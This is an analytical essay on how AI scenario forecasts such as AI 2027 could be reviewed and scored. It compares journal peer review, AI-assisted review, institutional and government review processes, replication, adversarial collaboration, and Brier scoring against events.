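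The *BMJ* trial also shows that a favorable review can be misleading because the reviewer may have missed a flaw. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected the papers had identified the biased randomization, compared with less than 40 percent of those who did not reject them.

Medical trials have standard methods and familiar kinds of error, so these reviewers may have had an easier task than someone assessing a forecast of AGI. Reviewers did much worse in an experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, describes it in slides included in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). The experimenters wrote a paper, made three variants with one major error each in a key contribution, and collected 79 reviews through the conference's normal process. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng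 and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the 79 identified an inserted flaw. Shah warns that the result may not generalize, and all three variants came from a single paper.

A careful reviewer could have caught some of the errors in AI 2027's timeline model from the write-up alone, such as the missing range for how much faster each doubling gets. But titotal found the bug in the research speedup by running the formula backward. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 commentary on epidemiology, observes that reviewers seldom have the data or the code, and would not realistically have time to check them anyway. AI 2027's code was public, so the main obstacle would have been time.

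What reviewers check also depends on the format of the submission. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, expected its 2026 reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices. If the AI 2027 team had submitted the story with the model as an appendix, reviewers could have followed that rule without looking at the model. A journal also wouldn't have reviewed the misleading graph that the team shared online.

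The evidence therefore supports dynomight's view that peer review is bad at finding errors, though not necessarily the guess that published papers contain 10 to 100 times more mistakes than people generally think. titotal studied one part of AI 2027 far more closely than most journals can expect an unpaid reviewer to.

### Reviewing with AI

AI systems have become much better at this kind of checking. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI to insert errors that undermined key claims into papers accepted at ICML 2025. The researchers then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, included the right passage among its top ten in 39.1 percent of cases.

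A year later, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reported a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them for 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. Adding different models found more errors, but running the same model again did not. The two studies used different fields and scoring rules, so the rise from 39 to 71 percent is only a rough measure of progress. The medical reviewers' rate of roughly 30 percent also comes from different papers. But the gap is large enough to suggest that journals that don't use AI miss many errors they could find for less than a dollar a paper.

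Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, of which only about seven matched a planted error. Some of the others may describe real flaws in the original papers and some are probably wrong, so someone has to sort through them.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Omissions are a serious problem in forecasting, too. AI 2027's timeline model left out diminishing returns to research until a human reader of the code prompted Lifland to add them.

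*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, where AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and other criteria. Such preferences are weaker evidence than a count of planted errors caught, because people are easily impressed by length. In another experiment that Shah presented, researchers rated ordinary reviews 3.73 on average on a seven-point scale, and rated versions padded with repetition 4.29.

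Many human reviews already involve AI, whether or not the rules allow it. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies, a complete ban or permission to use AI for limited tasks such as understanding the paper. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5 percent of those with limited permission reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or acceptance decisions.

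According to Litvak, two major economics associations have arranged to add reports from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to their journals' submission process. But authors can buy the same report themselves for about $50 per paper, so the case for journal review increasingly depends on what happens after someone finds an error.

### How long a journal takes

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published Grace and colleagues' survey in October 2025, two years after they collected the answers. By then, AI Impacts had collected the answers for its next survey. The wait was shorter for the study of 43 Intelligence Rising games, which *Futures* published in 2025, at most 17 months after the last game in July 2024.

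These delays include the time spent on analysis and writing, so they overstate how long review itself took. They also did little harm to the survey, which is still useful as a record of what researchers thought in 2023. A forecast goes out of date much faster. If AI 2027 had appeared two years later, in April 2027, the story's date for a superhuman coder would already have passed. The AI Futures Project replaced its timeline model in December 2025, eight months after publishing it, so a slow journal would still have been reviewing the old model.

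Mowshowitz's alternative was faster but still came too late for many readers. One reader objected under his post that most people who will ever read AI 2027 will have read the version from before the review. The site had almost a million visitors within weeks, but titotal's critique appeared more than two months after the launch.

However, sending a paper to a journal protects early readers only if the authors hold it back until review ends. Grace and colleagues released their paper in 2024, and the press and other researchers could use it for more than a year before the journal published it. This is normal in AI research, so journals mostly check work that people have already read.

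Conferences review papers faster than journals, taking about three months rather than two years, according to a reader of dynomight's post. The draft that became AI 2027 dated from December 2024, four months before publication, and the team spent part of that time collecting comments. A three-month conference review could have run during the same period. But the team would have had to finish the timelines forecast sooner, because it came together late in the project.

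### Who picks the critics

Dynomight complains that reviewers come from the same community as the people they review and think in similar ways. Each field has its own somewhat arbitrary idea of what counts as an error, and outsiders who disagree don't get to review. This is a fair worry about any journal that specializes in forecasting AI, but it applies to private comments too, and AI 2027 chose its own commenters. An independent editor would at least have had no stake in the result.

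titotal came from outside the field altogether. Mowshowitz complained that a physicist was holding a forecast of human affairs to the standards of physics, which no such forecast could meet. An editor might have chosen economists, who would probably have asked more about investment and the supply of chips, or machine learning researchers, who might have concentrated on the benchmarks. Whoever picks the reviewers largely decides what standard the work has to meet. A public critique leaves that to whoever turns up.

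The LessWrong commenter also valued anonymity, but the experimental evidence for it is weak. Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others not to, and both groups noticed about the same number of weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't help them notice more. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports another randomized trial at the *BMJ*, which revealed some reviewers' names to the authors and found no effect on the quality of the reviews.

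Those trials may miss part of the benefit of anonymity, since in a small field the people with the most to lose might refuse to review a colleague's work under their own name. But titotal had this protection without a journal by writing under a pseudonym.

### Who has to answer

Journals have a clearer advantage in making authors answer objections. Before a paper can appear, its authors must deal with each objection, and someone else decides whether they have. When criticism is made in public, authors can choose which points to answer. The LessWrong commenter thought AI 2027's authors had accepted only some of titotal's points in their reply, without clearly explaining why they ignored others. Mowshowitz thought the same reply was exactly how things should work, because the authors corrected mistakes, explained their disagreements and offered titotal $500 without being asked.

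Both descriptions are partly right. In June, Lifland listed the main disagreements and acknowledged three mistakes, but said he had not yet looked into some other objections. The project's detailed reply, which a journal editor would have insisted on before publication, came six months later.

Authors are also poor judges of criticism of their own work. In a 2022 experiment described in Shah's slides, authors rated positive reviews of their papers more highly than negative ones, even after the analysis controlled for other factors. This is a good reason to let someone else decide whether a reply is adequate, but that person doesn't have to work for a journal.

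A journal has little power over a paper after accepting it. Dynomight writes that readers find errors in published papers all the time, but that journals almost never withdraw the papers, and colleagues word their criticisms so gently that outsiders can't see them. AI 2027, by contrast, kept changing its model and publishing new dates after the launch. These revisions were voluntary, and a less conscientious team could have ignored titotal.

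Dynomight thinks the threat of rejection also makes authors hide their flaws, and suggests that some fields should punish mistakes more than others. Mathematics can be strict because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Forecasting is nearly the opposite, because nobody can check a predicted date for AGI until it has passed. A strict journal might just lead forecasters to stop admitting which numbers they guessed.

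The LessWrong commenter saw the opposite danger, that researchers who skip peer review exaggerate to get attention on social media. In the commenter's view, those who expect anonymous reviewers to pick their sentences apart write more cautiously. AI 2027 partly supports both views. It frankly admits guesswork in boxes throughout the story, but its team also promoted it with a graph that did not match their model.

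### What acceptance tells a reader

Someone who can't read code would like a sign that a competent person has. The value of a journal's acceptance depends on how often its reviewers catch serious errors. Suppose half of all timeline models have a serious error, and a journal accepts every sound model and rejects every model in which a reviewer finds one. If three reviewers together catch 64 percent of the errors, the share of accepted models with an error is

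(0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5) ≈ 26 percent

That is about half the original risk, which is a useful reduction. But if each reviewer has only the 1-in-79 chance from the AI conference experiment, three of them catch under 4 percent of the errors. About 49 percent of the accepted models are then still flawed, and acceptance is almost no evidence that a model is sound. Nobody has measured how often reviewers catch errors in timeline models. A journal that asked one reviewer to run the code would probably catch that kind of error at a much higher rate than either of these.

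Journals and conferences also reject good work, and their decisions depend heavily on who happens to review a paper. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate committees score the same papers in 2014, a later analysis found little correlation between their scores. Reviewers can also miss errors that are easy to check. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that a company searched 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them. Those 51 were about 1 percent of the papers, but each submission had at least three reviewers.

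Public criticism gives readers who find it much more information than an acceptance notice, which doesn't include reasons. titotal, for example, explained what was wrong in enough detail for others to argue with the critique. But the LessWrong commenter was surely right that far fewer people would read the critique than the scenario. A prominent link on the AI 2027 site could have solved much of this problem. Some journals and conferences now publish the reviews next to the paper, as ICML 2026 did for the papers it accepted, so a journal can give readers both the decision and the reasons.

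*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that review before publication is not always necessary, but that results should withstand wider scrutiny and replication. AI 2027's original timeline model did badly by that standard, and anyone who relied on its dates in April 2025 would have done better to wait for the criticism.

### Work that attracts no critics

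The reader who contrasted conferences with journals in a comment on dynomight's post also objected that smart public critique is "super heavy tailed", meaning that a few famous works get nearly all of it. Nobody writes long posts about papers that barely got into a specialist conference, the reader argued, but peer review ensures that some expert reads even those. The reader added that machine learning already works much as dynomight wanted, with quick posting and open argument, and seemed to function worse than the rest of computer science.

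titotal's critique supports the objection, since titotal wrote it only because the scenario kept spreading. Mowshowitz accepted this and advised anyone who wanted peer review to "Earn it with views." His rule makes some sense, because errors in a forecast that nobody reads do little harm. But a forecast can have few readers and still matter a great deal. A report that a dozen officials use to plan a budget will never attract the attention of a YouTube audience.

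Even famous forecasts get uneven attention from critics. Lifland considered AI 2027's takeoff forecast more important than its timelines forecast, but said it had received much less attention. By his estimate, the timelines model had taken about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario, but it received a large share of the best criticism. A journal editor could have had a different specialist review each of the five supplements.

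The specialists might not have read them carefully, however. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when the conference had 17,886 reviewers. At three reviews per paper, that is about four papers for each reviewer. Many reviewers were authors whom the conference required to review in return for considering their own papers. Such a system can give every paper some attention, but rarely as much as titotal gave AI 2027.

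Submitting an obscure forecast to a journal is clearly better than waiting for a critic who will probably never come. Journal review of a famous forecast would mainly have produced some of the same criticism sooner.

### Where a scenario could go

Journals publish work close to scenario forecasting. *Futures* published both the Intelligence Rising study and Bradfield and colleagues' history of scenario methods, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey by Grace and colleagues. All three report on things that had already happened, such as a set of games or a survey. Reviewers can ask how the researchers chose their participants and whether the conclusions follow from the records, but they cannot do this for a story about 2027.

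ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field of machine learning should do. The track received 743 submissions in 2026 and banned its reviewers from using AI. *AI 2027* would have been an awkward fit because it is a forecast and makes no recommendations. *AI 2040: Plan A* makes recommendations, but mostly to governments rather than to the field.

A scenario forecast may need peer review even to appear on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers share their papers. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it would host them. This rule would apply to a scenario if the moderators classed it as a position paper. Its writers could still publish it on their own website, as the AI 2027 team did.

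A more practical choice is to submit the parts that reviewers can check. For AI 2027, these would have been mostly in the supplements:

| Part of AI 2027 | What reviewers could check | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines forecast | Whether the code matches the write-up and fits past data | Whether long tasks really get easier to master |
| Compute forecast | The sources and arithmetic for chip production | Whether a war or new export rules will interrupt supply |
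| AI goals supplement | Whether it describes experiments on current systems accurately | What goals a future system will have |
| The story | Whether it agrees with the supplements and its citations support it | How a president or a company would act in a crisis |

Formal modeling, which Cowen demands, has the same limits. A model can calculate how fast computing power grows, but it can't reliably predict whether a committee of frightened officials will vote to slow down. Reviewers who insisted on a formal model of the vote would probably get one that relied on invented probabilities.

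The timelines forecast would have been the best candidate for a journal or conference. It had equations, public code and data to compare it with, and its dates drew much of the public attention. The team could have submitted it in early 2025, published the scenario in April with a note that the model was under review, and later posted the reviewers' reports. The editor would have needed to find someone willing to run the code, and the team would have had to explain in writing any objection it rejected. titotal could still have written the critique.

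## Other ways to check a scenario forecast

Outsiders can still check a scenario that doesn't suit a journal. Research institutes, governments and a few nonprofits run review systems that could assess it. Critics can also rebuild the forecaster's model, or work with the forecaster to agree on a test.

### Review inside a research institute

RAND reviews its reports before publishing them. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* calls for engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Transparency, for example, requires authors to document their assumptions, data, methods and funding as fully as is feasible. RAND applies the standards at the start of a project, during it and when the product is ready for review.

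The AGI forecasting report by Sarma and colleagues was an unusual test of this system because language models wrote most of its prose. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turned them into drafts. The researchers corrected the drafts and sent them back to the models dozens of times. The researchers found references to papers that did not exist, misattributed quotations, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. In addition to RAND's usual review, each of the four authors checked every reference in the manuscript.

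While the team worked on the report, four companies released major models within 25 days in November and December. On 5 February 2026, while the report was under review, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. The team added late developments but seems to have updated only part of the text for at least one of them. One chapter says that a Google model scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but a table in the next chapter still describes the leading models as "well below expert level" on such tasks.

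A clearer error is in a footnote that describes Kokotajlo as moving his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. This repeats the newspapers' mistake of comparing an old mode with a new median. The RAND report thanks Kokotajlo, among others, for feedback. Neither error affects the report's advice, but both remained after several rounds of checking.

RAND did not print the reviewers' comments with the report, so readers can't tell what the reviewers objected to. After authors revise a draft, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also have one or two outside experts evaluate the new version as arbiters. A scenario team could copy this step with little effort by asking one outsider to read the objections and decide whether the revised draft addresses them.

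### Review by governments and outside experts

The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers. Specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

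The writers had full discretion over the content, so the reviewers could not force a change. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair of the first edition the final decision on wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. This is a good rule for scenario forecasts too, because it lets authors keep their best guess while showing readers who rejects it.

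The second edition contains four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has a historical analogue. The one for stalling is passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960, and the one for acceleration is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. The report calls all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities.

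Even with this much review, the numbers soon went out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 30 minutes and was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would have taken a year and a half to reach about three hours, but METR measured a horizon of about that length in May.

The UK government says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was one of the models for its rules. The IPCC's own process, which the IPCC (2024) sets out in a fact sheet, demands much more of authors:

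1. Experts comment on a first draft. For the IPCC's fifth assessment, people could register as reviewers by declaring their own expertise.
2. Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on a first version of the summary for policymakers.
3. Governments comment on the final summary, then meet to approve it line by line.

IPCC authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and review editors make sure they have considered the substantive ones. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the final report, so anyone can look up how the authors dealt with an objection.

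All this takes a lot of work and time. The IPCC's sixth assessment received 206,478 comments. The IPCC counts 234 authors for the part on physical science, and reviewers sent them 74,849 comments on the first two drafts, or about 320 per author. According to the IPCC, experts began reviewing the part on reducing emissions in January 2020, and governments finished considering it in April 2022.

A scenario team can still reply to comments in writing. If AI 2027's hundred or so commenters had left 20 comments each, its five authors would have had to write 400 replies each, more per person than the climate scientists wrote. But a team could group similar comments, as CFG did, and publish one answer to each group.

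### Paid reviews that anyone can read

The Unjournal is a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research in public without publishing the research itself. According to its *Evaluation Process*, the team picks a paper that matters and contacts the authors. It needs permission from early-career researchers but not from established ones. A manager then recruits two or three evaluators, who get five weeks or more to write a report and rate the work, stating how confident they are in each rating. The authors have about two weeks to respond. The Unjournal then publishes the evaluations, the response and the manager's summary. The process takes 7 to 10 weeks.

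The Unjournal's evaluation period starts only when it gives a paper priority. Its first evaluation of the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is dated 29 July 2024, 21 months after the tournament ended (The Unjournal, 2024). If it had given AI 2027's timelines forecast priority on the day of release, its evaluations would have come out at about the same time as titotal's critique.

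They would probably have been less thorough. The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* offers $200 to $400 per evaluation, which pays for few hours of an expert's time. *For research authors* says that The Unjournal may ask for code and data but does not insist, because replication is not its main purpose. The evaluators also cannot require changes. Under the February 2023 pilot rules in The Unjournal's *Mapping evaluation workflow*, they judged a paper as it stood on a fixed date, and its authors could ignore the evaluations but could not keep them from readers.

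Fully independent reviewers are hard to find in such a small field. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports two favorable evaluations of a survey on safety practices at AGI companies, and discloses a minor conflict of interest in one of them. A scenario team should expect such conflicts and ask reviewers to state them.

Open Philanthropy had earlier commissioned reviews of a 2021 report in which its researcher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers, who included Kokotajlo, gave their own probabilities for the premises, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 70 percent. The reviews appeared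 publicly with Carlsmith's replies.

This format would suit a scenario forecast very well. A reviewer might accept the date for a superhuman coder but give only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year. The authors and their readers would then know where the disagreement is, whereas a general comment that the story seems too fast gives the authors little to work with.

### Rebuilding the model

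Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals have built most of the influential forecasting models, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. They compare this with climate modeling, where large groups of experts have built competing models over decades. They recommend four remedies:

- Independent researchers should replicate the leading models and test how sensitive the results are to each important input.
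- Other teams should build models with a different structure, to find out whether forecasts agree because they are right or because they share a blind spot.
- "Red teams" should try to construct situations in which a forecast fails.
- Someone should list the assumptions of the main models side by side.

Their leading example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a sensitivity analysis shows how much this affects the date. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if the true requirement is ten times higher than the estimate, the date is log 10 / log 5, or 1.4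 years, later. If it is a million times higher, the date is 8.6 years later. But if growth slows to a doubling each year, the same millionfold error makes the date 20 years later. A critic who varied only the brain estimate would miss how much its effect depends on the growth rate.

titotal and Thomas Kwa did some of this for AI 2027's timeline model, but both volunteered, and nobody is responsible for checking the next model. Sarma and colleagues want universities, civil society, governments and international bodies to share that job, so that it doesn't depend on one institution.

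They also want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and the people who check forecasts should be independent of them too. The mathematics test FrontierMath shows why. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model.

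Sarma and colleagues admit that institutions like these will come too late if AGI is only a year or two away. A single replication avoids this problem because one competent person can finish it in weeks.

### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. They write down their disagreement in terms both accept, choose a question whose answer they will know soon, and state in advance how each possible answer would change their minds. Bets on AI 2027, such as Basch's, do part of this, but the loser only has to pay and doesn't have to change any other belief.

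Suppose Ann puts the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, and Bob puts it at 10 percent. They consider asking whether an AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027.

| | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 10% | |
| Superhuman coder by 2028, if yes | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Superhuman coder by 2028, if no | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
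| Superhuman coder by 2028, overall | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

Each overall figure is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each answer. For Ann, that is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. The question is good because either answer would halve the gap between Ann's and Bob's forecasts. If Bob had said 10 percent in both cases, the answer would not have changed his forecast, and they should have looked for another question.

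Good questions are hard to find. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which 22 people searched for questions that events would settle by 2030. The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side moved much toward the other during the study, and learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

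Disputes about dates should be easier to settle, because more of the evidence will be available soon. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress could be compressed into two within the next few years. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI would do better than human researchers on month-long research projects. The AI 2027 team and its critics could have agreed on a similar question before publication.

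Some disputes may be impossible to settle by testing. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone won't settle its disputes. Even then, a collaboration can show whether two people disagree about facts, how to model them, or values.

### The methods compared

The times in the table cover different amounts of work. The times for RAND and the *International AI Safety Report* include much of the writing, while the time for The Unjournal covers only the evaluation.

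| Method | Who picks the reviewers | Do they run code? | Are the reviews public? | Time | Who can require changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | Editor or program committee | Seldom | Sometimes | Three months to two years | Editor or committee |
| Sarma and colleagues' report at RAND | RAND | The report had no model | No | About five months | RAND, as publisher |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments nominate the main panel | Not a stated step | Dissent can appear in a note | About a year | Chair and writers |
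| IPCC | Experts can register themselves | Not a stated step | Yes, with replies | Over two years | Governments, for the summary |
| The Unjournal | Evaluation manager | Not required | Yes, with a response | 7 to 10 weeks | Nobody |
| Independent replication | The replicator volunteers, or a funder hires one | Yes | If the replicator publishes | Weeks to months | Nobody |
| Adversarial collaboration | Organizer or the two sides | Only if the dispute is about a model | Usually in a joint report | Months, then a wait for events | Nobody, but both sides commit to a test |

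A small team should probably combine two of these methods. It could pay someone to replicate its model before publication, then ask several critics for public reviews that give a probability for each major step in the story. This would check both the calculations and the judgments in about three months, although the team would still decide what to change.

### A checklist for readers

Readers can ask six questions about a forecast that has had none of these reviews. The table applies them to Take-off, the fastest of CFG's five scenarios, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent.

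| Question | Result for Take-off |
|---|---|
| Do the authors say how likely the story is? | Fails as a forecast |
| Could a stranger tell whether each milestone has happened? | Mostly passes |
| Do the authors separate measurements from judgments? | Passes |
| Can an outsider redo the reasoning? | Passes in part |
| Has someone the authors did not choose checked it, with public objections? | Fails |
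| Do the authors give a cutoff date and say what would prove them wrong? | Passes in part |

CFG chose not to give probabilities and says its scenarios are not predictive, so they fail the first test. CFG's *The future of AI* presents them as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for planning.

The milestones are unusually precise. For example, misuse of AI counts as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3 percent in an election. The threefold speedup that defines automated AI research is harder for an outsider to observe, because it counts even if no company uses AI that way. CFG also defines a narrow American lead over China inconsistently, first as less than one year, then as at least one year when it explains which combinations it ruled out. The first definition is surely the intended one, because the explanation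 makes no sense with the second.

CFG explains that the size of the largest training run in 2024 is an outside estimate and that the later growth rates reflect the story of each scenario. It calls its yearly scores for automated AI research "demonstrative only". It also takes some of its upper limits on computing power from AI 2027, so any agreement between Take-off and AI 2027 is weak evidence for either.

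An outsider can check some of the calculations. CFG starts with 4.6 × 10²⁶ computing operations for the largest training run of 2024. In Take-off, this grows 3.5-fold a year, and on the simplest reading the growth factor shrinks by a tenth each year. If 2025 gets the full 3.5, the largest run of 2030 uses

4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5 × 3.15 × 2.84 × 2.55 × 2.30 × 2.07 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations.

That exceeds 10²⁹, which CFG cites as a technical upper bound for 2030. If the slowdown already applies in 2025, the result is about 9 × 10²⁸, just below the bound. To decide whether the scenario exceeds its own limit, a checker would have to look up the slowdown's starting year in CFG's table of growth rates.

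The choice of scenarios is harder to reproduce. CFG describes four kinds of combination that it discarded from the original 512. Applying all four rules leaves 210. (The rules allow five of the eight combinations of one set of three factors, seven of the eight combinations of another three, and three of the four combinations of two more. The ninth factor is unrestricted, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2.) CFG then narrowed these through internal discussion, so another team following the same description could easily have ended up with different storylines.

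CFG chose its own reviewers and published only a few examples of what they changed, so it fails the fifth test, as AI 2027 did at launch. On the last test, CFG gives April 2025 as its cutoff but lists the February 2025 Paris AI summit among the events that came afterward. In Take-off, an AI scores 1.21 on the research benchmark RE-Bench by the end of 2025. Readers can compare that figure with the real one, but CFG doesn't say what score would lead it to revise or drop the scenario.

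## Scoring a scenario against events

To check a scenario against events, someone has to turn the story into a list of claims and decide beforehand how to judge each one. One claim in *AI 2027* is nearly ready to score because it gives a source, a number and a year. In the story, only 4 percent of people name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the "most important problem". But Gallup asks the question more than once a year, so a grader would still have to choose between the yearly average and the highest single result.

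### From a story to a list of claims

The work has four steps:

1. Copy out every statement tied to a date, and drop those that were already true when the story appeared.
2. For each one, write down the source that will settle it, the threshold, the deadline and who decides if the result is unclear.
3. Give each claim a probability.
4. After the deadlines, compare the probabilities with what happened.

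Vague predictions need the most work before anyone can score them. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define "powerful AI" precisely enough to prove the prediction right or wrong, and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true under that definition. It also describes what progress before 2027 would need to look like, so readers can check early whether the prediction is on course.

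*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows a simple way to attach probabilities to predictions. In each of five categories, including logistics, video and math, it gives AI about an 80 percent chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing a harder one. If those estimates are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

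AI 2027 gives no probabilities for most of its claims, so graders can only count hits or estimate how far reality is ahead of or behind the scenario. A count of hits is hard to interpret because it doesn't account for how likely each event was. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which makes 48 percent fully right. That would be an extremely good result if each event had a 20 percent chance of happening, but a terrible one if they were all nearly certain.

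### The Brier score

The Brier score takes the probabilities into account. For each claim, the grader subtracts the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability and squares the difference. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares over all claims. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

The table uses four of AI 2027's claims about 2025, with outcomes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The two forecasters and their probabilities are invented.

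| Claim | Did it happen? | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading AI company reaches $18 billion in annualized revenue | Yes, about $20 billion | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| An AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | No, 74.5% | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June | No, October | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.81 |
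| AI personal assistants struggle to get widespread use | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | | 0.41 |

Both forecasters thought most of the claims would come true, but only half did. The bold forecaster scores much worse for being confident and wrong about two of them.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is

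p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster reports, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

### Why linked claims count for less

Suppose an author gives ten claims a 70 percent chance each, and all ten fail. The Brier score is 0.49. If the claims are independent, this result had about a 6 in a million chance, so the author's probabilities were almost certainly wrong. But if all ten depend on whether AI speeds up AI research, so that they all come true or all fail, the chance of ten failures is 30 percent, and the author may have been unlucky.

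Most cases fall in between. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* claims are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, ten claims are worth 1.8 independent tests, and no number of claims is worth more than two.

When the AI 2027 team invited skeptics to bet, most of the offers were in effect the same bet, on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028. The team therefore asked for bets on what would happen if it did.

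### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider graded the first three years covered by Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The grader extracted 35 predictions and scored each from 0 (clearly wrong) to 2 (clearly right) for accuracy and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then Kokotajlo's colleague, so the result is not fully independent.

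| Verdict | Predictions for 2022 | Predictions for 2023 | Predictions for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

(The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. The grader thought the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. Every clearly wrong prediction was rated at least 3 for difficulty, so Kokotajlo got nothing clearly wrong that most experts would have got right.

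One of the most impressive hits was an estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. The grader first compared this with a model that had used a fourteenth as many, but switched to xAI's Grok-2 after a reader pointed out that it had used 3 × 10²⁵.

The worst misses were the predictions that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that many new chip factories would end the chip shortage. By the grader's count, seven factories opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips.

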